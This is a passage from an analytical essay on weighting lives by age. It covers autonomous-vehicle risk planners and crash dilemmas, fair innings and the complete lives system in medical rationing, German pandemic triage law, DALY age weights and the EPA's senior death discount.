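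Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner calculates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have accurate positions for both vehicles while the other driver is unaware of it. They also say that the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party, but this criticism seems wrong because the planner's harm formula assigns the larger jolt to the lighter party.

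Their own planner estimates how predictable the car is to others. In 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a car that minimised risk from its own perspective with one that balanced everyone's perspectives. The balanced car's own risk was 7.5% to 8.7% higher, and the risk to each of the other road users was 8.4% to 22.3% lower. A car that considered only other people's perspectives produced the highest overall risk, because it put itself in so much danger. These figures are based on the car's predictions of how others would estimate risk, using uncertainty levels the researchers chose by hand, so they do not predict injuries either.

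### How severity can bring in age

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age and gender out of the harm model. Other engineers might include age to predict injuries more accurately. Suppose a certain impact would seriously injure a 30-year-old cyclist with a probability of 0.3 and a frail 75-year-old with a probability of 0.6. A car has to drive between them, and in the middle of the gap it has a 1% chance of hitting each. The total risk of serious injury is 3 + 6 = 9 in 1,000.

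If the car moves towards the younger cyclist, the chance of hitting him might rise to 1.5% and the chance of hitting the older one might fall to 0.6%. Collisions become slightly more likely, but the total risk of serious injury falls to 8.1 in 1,000. The car now treats a collision with the older cyclist as twice as bad, although nobody has given it a weight for age.

This hidden weight favours the old, and counting life-years would do the opposite. If the injuries were deaths and the car counted life-years, hitting the younger cyclist would mean an expected loss of 15.1 years (0.3 × 50.3) and hitting the older one 7.5 years (0.6 × 12.5), so the car would move towards the older cyclist instead.

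Leaving age out also puts one cyclist at a disadvantage. If the planner used an average harm of 0.45 for both, the car would stay in the middle, and the older cyclist would run twice the younger one's risk of serious injury. Designers can give the two cyclists the same chance of being hit or the same chance of being hurt, but not both. Giving them the same chance of being hurt seems closer to equal weighting, because it counts the same injury equally whoever suffers it, but Rule 9 of the German ethics commission seems to forbid this option.

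A planner can also weight people unequally by accident. In an *Enter Technico* review of a book by Paulo and Kirchmair, Hölzer (2025) notes that sensors have more trouble detecting children because they are smaller, and that training data may contain too few examples of some groups. The Munich planner adds up risk only for the road users it detects, so it gives zero weight to anyone it misses.

Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, describes two more ways a car could come to treat people differently. Studies have found that human drivers yield to pedestrians differently according to age and race, so a car that learns from human drivers may do the same. American courts also award more for the death of someone who earned more, so a manufacturer that measured the severity of harm by its likely legal costs would have a reason to make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods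 than in poor ones.

### Whether crash dilemmas occur

Many engineers think that self-driving cars will rarely have to choose whom to kill. In Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem,' They've Already Screwed Up* (2016), Andrew Chatham of Alphabet's X division said that its cars had met nothing close to a trolley case in millions of miles. David Twohig, an engineer who used to work for the robotaxi company Waymo, called the problem a myth in August 2026. Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* reports his view that a self-driving car should in theory never get into a situation where it cannot prevent an accident, though the magazine sounds doubtful.

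Himmelreich argues more carefully that dilemmas are rare, because they require a car that cannot avoid a collision yet has enough control to choose the victim. If the car's systems fail, they may well fail together, leaving it unable to steer. If a pedestrian steps in front of a working car at low speed, the car can choose to hit a wall instead, but this will probably only injure its passenger. At a speed that would kill the passenger, the car may have no time to choose.

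This casts doubt on the case of the passenger and the three pedestrians, in which the brakes fail, the steering still works and hitting the wall would kill the passenger. The doubt is weaker when everyone at risk is outside the car. A car can kill a pedestrian at a speed that leaves its passenger unhurt, so it could still have to hit either one pedestrian or three.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids have a different objection, summarised by Himmelreich, that doesn't depend on dilemmas being rare. They argue that trolley cases are a poor model because many people decide how a car will behave, in advance and under uncertainty, and because trolley cases ignore relevant questions of legal and moral responsibility.

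Himmelreich himself rejects the argument that such dilemmas are too rare to matter, because even rare cases will happen eventually and the car must be programmed to do something. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. One dilemma per 12 billion miles would then mean about 1,000 a year. Self-driving cars have not yet driven far enough to rule out that rate. Developpez.com's *Waymo déclare que ses véhicules autonomes étaient impliqués dans des accidents…* puts Waymo's total at 440 million kilometres, or about 273 million miles, which would have given its whole fleet only about a 2% chance of meeting one dilemma.

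The planner suggests another reply, that cars share out risk even when no crash is imminent. Goodall (2014), in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, points out that an automated car must continually decide how much risk to accept and how to divide it between itself and the vehicles around it. Ordinary manoeuvres can lead to crashes. O'Malley (2026), in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style…*, reports that a Waymo collided with an oncoming motorbike in London in June while trying to turn right out of a queue of traffic.

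Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so small choices add up. Suppose the fleet passes cyclists a billion times a year. If the cars keep close to them, 20 cyclists and 5 passengers are seriously injured. If the cars move over towards oncoming traffic, 10 cyclists and 10 passengers are. An engineer who chooses the wider distance therefore adds 5 passenger injuries a year and prevents 10 cyclist injuries, though no car ever chooses between two people who are certain to be hurt. The ex ante argument is more persuasive here than in a crash, because nobody's risk on any one trip exceeds 2 in 100 million.

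Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 Germans to position a self-driving car between two other road users. Any collision would kill everyone involved, and the middle position made a collision least likely. On average, participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves riding in the self-driving car. When one vehicle held one person, each extra person in the other moved the car only about 2 steps further from the fuller vehicle on a 99-step scale. The results suggest that people are more willing to accept a slightly higher risk for the sake of others than to buy a car that would sacrifice them.

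The study is also separate evidence that people care how many lives are saved. Hölzer thinks that the 81.6% in Bigman and Gray's second study favoured ignoring the number of lives rather than saving more of them. If he is right, Bigman and Gray's study no longer supports saving the greater number, but the German results still do.

He concludes that cars should brake by default in an imminent crash rather than swerve, partly because current systems can't reliably detect people's age or status and can't always count the people ahead. This rule covers what to do in many emergencies, but not how fast the car should have been going or how much room it should have left.

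The Munich planner is designed around risk rather than dilemmas, but it would still produce an answer if the car had to kill either its passenger or three pedestrians. With every relevant probability and harm set to 1, the terms for equality and for the worst-off are the same for both options. The average risk is 1/4 if the car swerves and 3/4 if it stays on course, so the car swerves and kills the passenger. But if the three pedestrians had crossed illegally and each had a responsibility score of 0.7, together they would count as 0.9 of a person. The car would then kill all three unless the passenger's own score was above 0.1.

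## Fair innings and the complete lives system

German and EU law forbid programming a self-driving car to value a 20-year-old's life above a 60-year-old's. Hospitals that ration organs or intensive-care beds have not always followed such a rule. There are three main arguments for putting the young first: they have more years to gain, they have not yet had the share of life that the old have had, and anyone who planned a whole life in advance would want more protection in youth than in old age. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) drew on all three for their complete lives system in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*.

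Suppose a hospital has one course of treatment left, and both a 20-year-old and a 60-year-old will die without it. The 20-year-old would live to 80 if treated, a gain of 60 years. The 60-year-old would live to 84, a gain of 24. (People who have reached 60 can expect to die later than people of 20, because they have already survived the risks in between.)

Sometimes the choice is between one patient and several. If the 20-year-old needs a ventilator for 30 days and three 60-year-olds need it for 10 days each, the hospital can save either the one or the three.

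### More years to gain

A hospital that wants its treatment to do the most good will save the 20-year-old, because saving 60 years of life does more good than saving 24. *Healthcare Priorities* calls this the efficiency justification. Older patients are also less likely to benefit from intensive care, and those who survive tend to have more health problems afterwards.

On this argument, age matters only because it affects how many years a person stands to lose. If the 20-year-old had a cancer that left only ten years to live, the hospital would treat the 60-year-old instead. In the decision rule, age changes the size of the loss, ℓ, while everyone's weight, *w*, stays at 1. Treatment would give the 20-year-old 60 more years and a 60-year-old 24, so saving the 20-year-old counts for 60 ÷ 24, or 2.5, times as much. The hospital would therefore treat the 20-year-old rather than two 60-year-olds,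 who would gain 48 years between them, but would treat three 60-year-olds, who would gain 72, rather than the 20-year-old.

### A share of life already had

John Harris, who devised the survival lottery, discussed the fair innings argument in *The Value of Life* (1985). The term comes from cricket, where an innings is a player's or team's turn to bat. According to the argument, everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, say 70 years. Dying is a misfortune for anyone who wants to go on living, but dying young is also a tragedy. *Balancing Equity and Efficiency in the Allocation of Health Resources* describes people who die early as "cheated" and people who outlive the normal span as being on "borrowed time".

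The fair innings argument can favour the young even when the old would gain more years. In an example from *Explaining rule of rescue obligations in healthcare allocation*, a hospital can give five more years to a 40-year-old or six to a 70-year-old, and many people would choose the 40-year-old. The philosophers Kappel and Sandøe compared choosing the older patient to "giving money to the rich instead of the poor". Strictly, a fair-innings claim depends on how old a patient would be at death without treatment. A 20-year-old who wants a drug to prevent a heart attack at 85 therefore has no fair-innings claim against a 60-year-old who will die this week without treatment.

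Harris treated the normal lifespan as a threshold. Everyone below it has an equal claim to reach it and takes priority over anyone above it. With a threshold of 70, the 20-year-old and the 60-year-old have equal claims, and both come before a patient of 75. With a threshold of 60, the 60-year-old has already had a full innings, so the 20-year-old takes priority. The choice between them therefore depends on where the threshold is set, which seems hard to justify.

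The economist Alan Williams avoided this problem in 1997 by replacing the threshold with a sliding scale. *Value judgment of health interventions from different perspectives* describes his proposal to value extra years more highly when they go to people who would otherwise fall short of a fair innings. Williams measured an innings by its quality as well as its length. He included himself among the people who should give way, and *One and done?* quotes him as saying that the argument "calls for self-restraint by us elderly". On his version, the 20-year-old has the stronger claim however long the normal span is, because someone who dies at 20 falls 40 years further short of it than someone who dies at 60.

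Some evidence suggests that the public agrees. In studies with hypothetical patients, people's preferences fitted fair innings better than its rivals. One rival, proportional shortfall, gives priority to patients who would lose a larger fraction of their remaining healthy life. The 20-year-old and the 60-year-old would tie on that measure because both are about to lose all of theirs.

### Planning one's own life

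Norman Daniels, in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988), asked how one person would spread a limited amount of health care over their whole life without knowing their current age. He argued that a prudent planner would put life-saving treatment early, because a person must survive youth to reach old age.

Suppose 1 person in 100 gets a fatal illness at 20 and another 1 in 100 gets one at 60, and the health service can afford to cure only one of these groups. If it cures the older patients, illness at 20 still shortens life by an average of 0.6 years across the population (1% of 60). If it cures the younger patients, illness at 60 shortens life by an average of 0.24 years, so a planner minimizing the years lost would cure the younger patients.

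Now suppose the illness at 60 is three times as common and costs a third as much to cure. Protecting the young then means an expected loss of 0.72 years per person, compared with 0.6 for protecting the old, so a planner who wants the longest expected life protects the old. The break-even point is again 2.5 older patients for each younger one, as it was when the hospital counted years. But the prudent choice is definite only once the planner has decided which years matter most. Someone who cares above all about reaching 60 would protect the young however common the later illness was. Someone who cares above all about reaching 70 would protect the old, because that leaves a 1% chance of missing the goal instead of 3%.

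Daniels's argument also depends on the policy lasting for decades. Accepting less care at 60 in exchange for more at 20 makes sense only if the health service did offer the person more at 20.

### The complete lives system

Persad and colleagues, who all worked on bioethics at the US National Institutes of Health, wanted a way to ration organs, vaccines and other treatments that are too scarce to go round. They assessed eight principles and thought none was enough alone. They rejected "first come, first served" because it favours people with money, information and connections. They also rejected treating the sickest first, since a patient who is healthier today may be worse off by the time the next liver arrives. Rewarding people for past service survived only for rare cases such as former organ donors. Their system keeps five principles:

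- **Youngest first:** people who have had the fewest years have the strongest claim.
- **Prognosis:** a patient who would live for many years comes before one who would live for a few weeks.
- **Save the most lives:** other things being equal, five lives come before one.
- **Lottery:** chance decides between patients whose claims are roughly equal.
- **Instrumental value:** in a public health emergency, people whose work saves others, such as vaccine makers, may go first.

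When the choice is between one 20-year-old and one 60-year-old, the first two principles favour the 20-year-old and the number of lives is equal, so the 20-year-old has the better chance. Persad and colleagues count every year of life as equally valuable and hold that justice requires a fair distribution of those years. The World Health Organization's age weights instead assumed that a year is worth more to a young person.

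The complete lives system is meant to help people live complete lives, so it does not always give priority to the young. For example, a child who would die within months even with a transplant has lived very little, but the transplant could not give that child a complete life.

Hospitals would find the system fairly easy to run because they can quickly check a patient's age from identity documents. Age is also harder to misrepresent than sickness, which some transplant centres have exaggerated in their patients.

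### Why infants rank below adolescents

Persad and colleagues draw a curve of priority against age that is highest between roughly 15 and 40 and lower for both the very young and the old. They think it would be wrong to consider only who has had the least life, because newborns would then come first.

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel give two reasons for giving adolescents priority over infants. Adolescents have received years of care and schooling, which will be wasted if they die. They also have developed personalities, with long-term plans that only a complete life can fulfil. The paper quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought most people find a three-year-old's death worse than an infant's, and an adolescent's worse still.

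Fair innings alone does not support this ranking. *The badness of death and priorities in health* compares six groups, from 20-week fetuses to 70-year-olds, and lists which principles favour each. Fair innings favours every group except the 70-year-olds. The two principles that favour 15- and 30-year-olds over infants are a modified youngest-first principle and value to society. Persad and colleagues reject social value as a reason for priority by age, so the ranking depends on how well they can defend modifying youngest-first.

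Samuel Kerstein and Greg Bognar argued in 2010 that the complete lives system discriminates unfairly against children, and that its proponents could not defend this. They asked why, if past investment earns priority, a diplomat or a business leader should not come first. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) replied in *Standing By Our Principles* that priority depends on the investment people are morally entitled to have received by a given age. On their view, everyone is entitled to food and basic education, but nobody is entitled to diplomatic training. A poor adolescent therefore gets the same priority as a rich one, even if the poor one went to a much worse school.

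This answers the point about diplomats, but their explanation of the curve raises another problem. They describe it as a balance in which investment raises a person's priority until young adulthood and then levels off, youth counts for less every year, and investment has the greater weight. Taken literally, this gives a 60-year-old higher priority than a newborn, because the 60-year-old keeps full credit for investment and still has some credit for youth. Only prognosis could then reverse that order. The argument about waste works better, since by 60 most of the investment has already produced its benefits.

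Kerstein and Bognar would also give adolescents priority over infants, but because they think infants are not yet persons. Persad and colleagues think the public would find this reason much harder to accept. They add that it misdescribes the choice. Choosing between an adolescent and an infant is wrenching in a way that giving a scarce vaccine to a person rather than a pig is not, and they take this as a sign that the adolescent and the infant are both persons with real claims.

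### One young life against several old ones

An argument can show that one person should come before another without showing by how much. Persad and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that justice does not specify how much more a deprived person should get, "but merely that he should receive more". *Is Public Health Environmentally Sustainable?* reports that, on their standard interpretations, all the common principles of distribution favour younger life over older, other things being equal. Other things are not equal in a choice between one life and three, so this preference for the young does not settle that choice by itself.

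The table applies the arguments to the hospital's patients. It assumes that numbers count when claims are equal.

| Argument | Against one 60-year-old | How many 60-year-olds outweigh the 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Most years gained | 20-year-old | Three |
| Fair innings with a threshold of 70 | Equal claims | Two |
| Fair innings with a threshold of 60 | 20-year-old | Unsettled |
| Fair innings on a sliding scale | 20-year-old | Depends on the scale |
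| Planner who wants the longest life | 20-year-old | Three |
| Planner who wants above all to reach 60 | 20-year-old | No number |
| Complete lives system | 20-year-old | Unsettled |

On the sliding scale, the missing number depends on how much more a year counts for someone who would otherwise die young. If a year counts double for someone who would otherwise die at 20, the 20-year-old's 60 years count as 120, and it takes six 60-year-olds to outweigh them. If a year counts triple, it takes eight. The idea of a fair innings gives no reason to choose double over triple.

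Persad and colleagues raised a similar case, in which one could save either a 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would each live another ten. They called the right choice "unclear". The principle of saving the most lives favours the three, while prognosis and youngest-first favour the one. If the three were instead 60 and would each gain 24 years, prognosis would also favour them, leaving only youngest-first in favour of the 20-year-old, which seems a weak reason to let three people die.

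Kerstein and Bognar objected that a system like this gives no real guidance, and offered three test cases. In their 2010 reply, Persad and colleagues said two of the cases were easier than they looked. They would save one 18-year-old who could live to 70 over two others who could not reach a complete life, and an infant who could live to 80 over a 20-year-old who would gain only five years. The third case is a choice between one 20-year-old who would gain four years and two 55-year-olds who would gain two years each, none of whom would reach a complete life. Persad and colleagues lean towards the 20-year-old, but accept a range of answers and think a lottery might be appropriate.

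They added that no principle should have five or ten times the weight of another, because the system would then in effect have only one principle. This roughly limits how much age can count, so a large enough group of 60-year-olds must presumably take priority over a smaller group of younger people.

An exact formula has problems of its own. Kerstein and Bognar proposed one that compares the ratio of years gained with the ratio of lives saved. Persad and colleagues tested it on a choice between giving two people 30 years each and giving 80 people one week each. The two would gain 60 years in total and the 80 about a year and a half, a ratio of just under 40 to 1. Because the 80 outnumber the two by exactly 40 to 1, the formula favors giving them the extra week, even though the two would each lose 30 years.

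The complete lives system is, in its designers' words, a framework and not an algorithm. A hospital committee can use a framework and argue over the difficult cases, but a machine that has to choose between one 20-year-old and three 60-year-olds has to weigh their lives numerically, and a programmer who set the weights could not claim that fairness had dictated them.

### The wish to go on living

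Harris was ambivalent about age. *The Value of Life* sets out both the fair innings argument and an argument against giving the young any priority. Everyone who wants to go on living stands to lose the same thing, the rest of their life, and none of them knows how long that will be. Harris held that each person's wish to stay alive deserves equal respect. A 60-year-old may want the next 24 years as badly as a 20-year-old wants the next 60, and may have more people depending on them.

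On this view, the hospital should draw lots between the two patients. Persad and colleagues accept lotteries for patients with similar prospects, but find them inappropriate when one person could gain 40 years and another only four months. Most people would probably agree about such an extreme case, even if they thought the 20-year-old and the 60-year-old should have equal chances. If every wish to live counts the same and numbers matter, the hospital should also save two 60-year-olds over one 20-year-old.

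The objection is stronger when the case involves a self-driving car. Fair innings concerns who should get a scarce resource, and a hospital that passes over a 60-year-old withholds a treatment that several people need. A 60-year-old pedestrian is asking only that the car not run him over, and it would be odd to tell him that he has already had enough years. His claim not to be killed doesn't seem to weaken as he gets older.

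### Unequal life expectancy

The three arguments treat disadvantaged groups very differently. A hospital that used the 2024 US life table to count each group's expected remaining years would value saving a 30-year-old American Indian or Alaska Native about 13% less than saving the average 30-year-old. Poverty and worse health care partly cause this group's shorter life expectancy, so the hospital would add to an existing injustice.

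Fair innings avoids this in an emergency. Two 30-year-olds who will both die tonight without help would have had equally short lives, so neither has priority. When a health service decides which diseases to prevent, Williams's version favours the group that can expect to die younger. But an American man of 30 can expect to die at about 78 and a woman of the same age at about 82, so the same reasoning gives men priority over women. Anyone who finds that unacceptable but would still favour poor people because they die younger has to explain why the two cases differ.

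Persad and colleagues let each society decide how long a complete life is. Different lengths may be reasonable between countries, but they would be a mistake within one. If a poor district's complete life were set at 65 years because people there tend to die at 65, its residents would lose priority at a younger age because they were poor. A single figure for the whole country prevents this. The prognosis principle could still disadvantage them, since poorer patients tend to have more illnesses and fewer expected years. Persad and colleagues already refuse to let a bad school lower an adolescent's priority, and the same reasoning implies that years of life expectancy lost to injustice shouldn't lower a patient's priority either.

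### Whether priority for the young is discrimination

A rule that favoured men over women or white patients over black ones would benefit one group at another's expense for life. Age is different because everyone who is 65 now was once 25. Daniels argues that since everybody ages, treating the young and the old differently does not mean treating people unequally over their whole lives. Persad and colleagues conclude that it would be ageist to give a 65-year-old less priority because of a stereotype about old people, but not ageist to do so because the person has already had more years.

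The reply doesn't show that any particular age rule is a good one. A hospital that refused care to 43-year-olds would also treat everyone who reached that age alike over a lifetime. It would still need a reason for the rule, and that reason would have to come from one of the three arguments.

It also assumes that the rule has been in force for a long time. Suppose a health service introduces priority for the young this year. Patients who are 65 now lose protection in old age without having had the extra protection at 25. The same problem arises in a pandemic, which may come once in a lifetime. A person who was 70 in 2020 had not been given priority for a ventilator in an earlier pandemic at 20. Such patients can accept that the young have had less life, but they never received the earlier benefit that was supposed to make up for their lower priority now.

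Infants pose a more serious problem. An infant who dies because an adolescent was treated first never reaches the favoured years. The claim that everyone passes through every age therefore supports putting the young before the old, but not putting adolescents before infants. Kerstein and Bognar's objection that this is unfair to children seems right, unless the argument from investment is strong enough to justify favouring adolescents on its own.

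### Age in pandemic triage

On 6 March 2020, as the coronavirus overwhelmed hospitals in Lombardy, the Italian society of intensive-care doctors, SIAARTI, published recommendations for choosing between patients. It warned that hospitals might eventually have to set an age limit for admission to intensive care. The stated aim was to keep scarce beds for patients more likely to survive, then for those with more years of life to save. SIAARTI was making the efficiency argument, not arguing that older patients had already had their share of life.

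A few countries adopted fair innings. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of Covid-19 guidelines, quotes the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society, which gave priority to "younger patients who have lived through fewer life stages" when patients had similar clinical priority. Age only breaks ties in this guideline, so a young patient with slightly lower clinical priority would not be treated ahead of one old patient, let alone three. The Canadian Medical Association made a similar suggestion, and Pakistan's National Bioethics Committee specified five age ranges to compare. Belgium's bioethics committee and Spain's health ministry rejected fair innings, which the ministry thought violated equal human dignity.

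Germany went further than Spain and excluded age by statute. In December 2021, after a complaint by people with severe disabilities, the Federal Constitutional Court ordered lawmakers to protect disabled patients if intensive care ran short. Parliament responded a year later with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act, which the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises. Doctors could consider only a patient's current, short-term chance of survival, not age, disability or frailty. Two experienced doctors normally had to agree on each decision, and they could not take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.

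Under section 5c, a 20-year-old with a 90% chance of surviving intensive care would have had priority over a 60-year-old with a 60% chance. If their chances had been equal, the 20-year-old's 36 extra years of life expectancy would have made no difference. As in German traffic law, age could matter only through its effect on the probability of death.

Fourteen doctors, supported by their union, the Marburger Bund, challenged the statute, and on 23 September 2025 the court declared it void. The official notice, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), cites the constitutional freedom to practise an occupation. The federal parliament had restricted that freedom without having the power to legislate on triage, a power that by default belongs to the states. As the Library of Congress explains, the court did not examine whether the rules themselves were acceptable.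 So it did not rule on banning the use of age, and the states could pass similar rules.

The German states have not yet agreed on a common rule, though Berlin's government promised to work with the others on one (Senat von Berlin, 2025). In April 2026 the German Disability Council (Deutscher Behindertenrat) demanded in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* that any new law exclude age, remaining lifetime and life expectancy as criteria. It also wants to forbid doctors to compare the survival chances of patients who all have a real prospect of surviving intensive care. More patients would die under such a ban. If each of 100 beds had to go to either a patient with a 90% chance of survival or one with a 60% chance, choosing at random would save about 75 people, while choosing the patient with the better chance would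 save about 90.

The state health ministers' conference, the Gesundheitsministerkonferenz (2026), agreed in June that Germany needs a statute. The ministers decided to commission a legal opinion on whether the states can pass it or the federation must, and what it must contain. Their resolution calls for protecting disabled people from discrimination and giving doctors legal certainty, but it does not mention age. The German constitution also lists disability, but not age, as a forbidden ground for disadvantaging someone, so a new law could protect disabled patients and still let doctors prioritize a 20-year-old over a 60-year-old.

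## Three attempts to put a number on age

A hospital committee can agree that younger patients come first without saying by how much, but an institution that adds up thousands of deaths has to pick a figure. Public health researchers chose one in the 1990s to measure the harm that diseases do, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) chose another in 2002 to value cleaner air, but both figures were later abandoned. GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities, still uses age weights to decide which programmes to fund.

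### The age-weighted life-year

One disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is the loss of one year of healthy life. A disease's total is the number of years people lose by dying early plus the years they spend ill, with each year of illness counted as a fraction of a year based on how bad the condition is. Christopher Murray, a doctor and economist, did most of the conceptual work, and the World Bank first presented the measure in 1993.

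Fox-Rushby (2002) explains that Murray wanted a death to count the same wherever it happened. He therefore measured every death against one standard, the long life expectancy of the Japanese, so that a 40-year-old's death in Nairobi counted as much as one in London. He included only two personal characteristics in the calculation, age and sex.

Age entered it twice. An older person has fewer years left to lose, and each of those years also had a weight that depended on the age at which the person would have lived it. At age *x* the weight was

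w(x) = 0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

where e is about 2.718. The factor *x* makes the weight rise from zero at birth. The last factor shrinks by about 4% with each year of age and eventually outweighs the rise. The two balance at 1 ÷ 0.04, or 25, where a year counts as 1.52 years. The weight is back to 1 at about 55 and down to 0.62 at 75.

The constant 0.1658 only scales the curve, to keep the world's total burden of disease the same after age weighting. Murray chose the other constant, 0.04, which determines the curve's shape, after consulting a group of public health experts and informally polling an advisory board. He judged that only values between 0.03 and 0.04 gave reasonable patterns.

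To weight the rest of someone's life, one adds up the weights of all the remaining years, which is the area under the curve. For a person who dies at age *a* and would have lived to age *b*, this comes to

W = 0.1658 × [e^(−0.04a) × (25a + 625) − e^(−0.04b) × (25b + 625)]

The 30-year-old passenger would have lived to 80, so she loses 0.1658 × (414.1 − 107.0) = 50.9 weighted years. Each 75-year-old pedestrian would have lived to 87 and loses 0.1658 × (124.5 − 86.3) = 6.3, which makes 19.0 for all three. Weighting cuts the pedestrians' total by nearly half, from 36 years, but hardly changes the passenger's 50 because her heavily weighted thirties and forties make up for her lightly weighted old age. About eight pedestrians now balance one passenger, compared with about four when every year counts the same.

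The standard DALY also discounted future years by 3% a year, on the grounds that people prefer health now to health later. This affects the crash more than one might expect:

| How years count | Passenger | Three pedestrians | Who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year equally | 50 | 36 | Pedestrians |
| With age weights | 50.9 | 19.0 | Pedestrians |
| With discounting | 25.9 | 30.2 | Passenger |
| With both | 29.6 | 16.1 | Pedestrians |

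With discounting alone, the car would kill the passenger, because most of her extra years lie decades away. Adding the age weights would make it spare her. According to the World Health Organization (WHO) chapter *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, some national studies discounted but left out the age weights, so two official versions of the same unit would have led to opposite choices.

In other cases the weights made almost no difference. Fox-Rushby calculates the benefit of treating a 35-year-old woman with bipolar depression who would otherwise die at 45. The discounted benefit is 13.81 DALYs with age weights and 13.76 without them.

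### Why a young adult's year counted for more

Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, defended the weights on the grounds that the young and the elderly depend on adults. People between 20 and 50 are the most likely to have small children or ageing parents who rely on them. On this defence, a year at 30 need not be worth more to the person who lives it, but other people lose more if that person dies. Unlike the fair innings argument, which favours people who have had less life, this one favours people who are more useful to others. Murray also appealed to human capital theory, in which economists value people by their productivity, much as they would machines. Wages, like the weights, tend to rise and then fall with age.

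The argument from social role suits population statistics much better than a choice between four people. The passenger may live alone, and one of the pedestrians may be raising a grandchild. A health ministry can accept such exceptions because they average out across a million deaths, but a car that used the weights would be estimating each person's social role from age alone.

In *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997), the economists Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson criticized the age weights, arguing that a year of life should have the same value at any age. They asked why, if social roles justified weighting people by age, they didn't also justify weighting them by occupation or income. The question was awkward for Murray because he had deliberately excluded such characteristics.

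Murray and his colleague Arnab Acharya replied, much as Daniels had in defending priority for the young, that everyone potentially lives through every age. The philosopher Dan Brock also thought this was the one reason for counting age but no other trait. But he objected to counting dependants at all, since that discriminates against people with few social ties, and doctors usually treat patients for their own sake. The fact that everyone ages also doesn't explain why the peak should be at 25. That choice rests on the argument from social role and on surveys of people's preferences. The WHO chapter reports that the surveys disagree about how much less the other ages should count, and that some found no reason to count them less at all.

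Some critics thought the weights treated children as worth less than adults, and *Burden of disease in Thailand* reports that Thailand's national study left them out for this reason. The critics were right about illness, since a year of sickness at age five counted as 0.68 years, less than half as much as one at 25. But a child's death counted for more than an adult's, because the weights applied to each year lost and a child had more years ahead. A newborn who would have lived to 80 lost 85.9 weighted years, and a 25-year-old lost 58.5.

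Anand and Hanson's other main objection was that measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources are separate tasks that need different information. A health ministry may want to know how many productive years malaria destroys, but that doesn't mean it should spend its money wherever it can save the most such years. Anand and Hanson argued that doing so would be inequitable. Similarly, someone who accepted 50.9 and 19.0 as measures of what society loses in each crash would still need a further argument that the car may kill the person whose death would be the smaller loss.

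The Global Burden of Disease study, the international project that publishes DALY estimates, dropped both age weights and discounting in its 2010 edition. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* says the study did this to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret. The ethical criticism probably also contributed to the decision, since several countries had already refused to use the weights. Today's DALYs still do not treat all deaths as equal, because they count the years lost, now without weights or discounting. By that count, the passenger's death is still a bigger loss than the deaths of all three pedestrians combined.

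### The EPA's senior discount

The EPA wanted to put a money value on preventing deaths so it could compare a regulation's benefits with its costs. Economists do this with the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $37 to escape a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $3.7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists do not mean this figure as a judgement of anyone's worth.

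According to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Administration Policy Shows No Respect For Seniors*, the Environmental Protection Agency had traditionally given every life the same value. In 2002 it used two methods to analyse Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to cut pollution from power plants. According to an article from the Federalist Society, one method valued every life at $6.1 million, while the other used $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for people over 70. Canada had also used a value 25% lower for people over 65, and the European Commission had recommended values that fell with age.

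The first method put the benefits of Clear Skies at $93 billion and the second at $11 billion, barely twice the cost. The discount for older people, which critics blamed for the gap, can explain only part of it. Even if everyone the plan saved had been over 70, valuing each life at $2.3 million instead of $6.1 million would have cut the benefits to about $35 billion. The rest of the gap must have come from other differences between the two analyses.

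Campaigners called the lower figure the "senior death discount". In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* described a small protest where demonstrators wore stickers advertising a 37% senior discount. Speakers also attacked the method at public meetings the EPA was holding for older Americans around the country. At the last meeting, in Baltimore on 7 May, the agency's head, Christie Whitman, gave in. Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003) quotes her: "EPA will not, I repeat, not, use age-adjusted analysis in decision making."

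The EPA's age discount was smaller than the other two methods imply. If the car used the EPA's figures, the three pedestrians would count for $6.9 million and the passenger for $3.7 million, so the passenger would die. These figures give her 1.6 times the weight of each pedestrian, well below the 3 she would need to equal all three. Counting life-years gives her a weight of about 4, and the old DALY formula about 8, yet neither provoked nearly as much public anger. Perhaps this is because the EPA had printed two prices side by side, where anyone over 70 could read their own, while a weight inside an integral is harder to publicize.

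The Federalist Society article complained that non-economists had confused economic value with moral value. This is partly right, but the figures were used to help decide how much protection people got, so it is not surprising that older people took them personally. Center for Effective Government's *EPA Blasted for 'Senior Death Discount'* (2003) says the White House budget office had pushed the method, which the EPA also used for a rule on snowmobile emissions.

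The economists Robert Hahn and Scott Wallsten defended the discount with a story about a town whose fire service could rescue either a group of older people or a group of toddlers. Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* answered that a real town would have enough pumps for both. That answer is weak, since no government can afford to prevent every death. A better answer is that clean air involves no such choice. When a fire crew or a car gives the old lower priority, someone younger survives. Cleaner air reaches everybody, so a lower value for people over 70 moved no protection to the young. It only weakened the case for the regulation, and without the regulation the young would have breathed dirtier air too.

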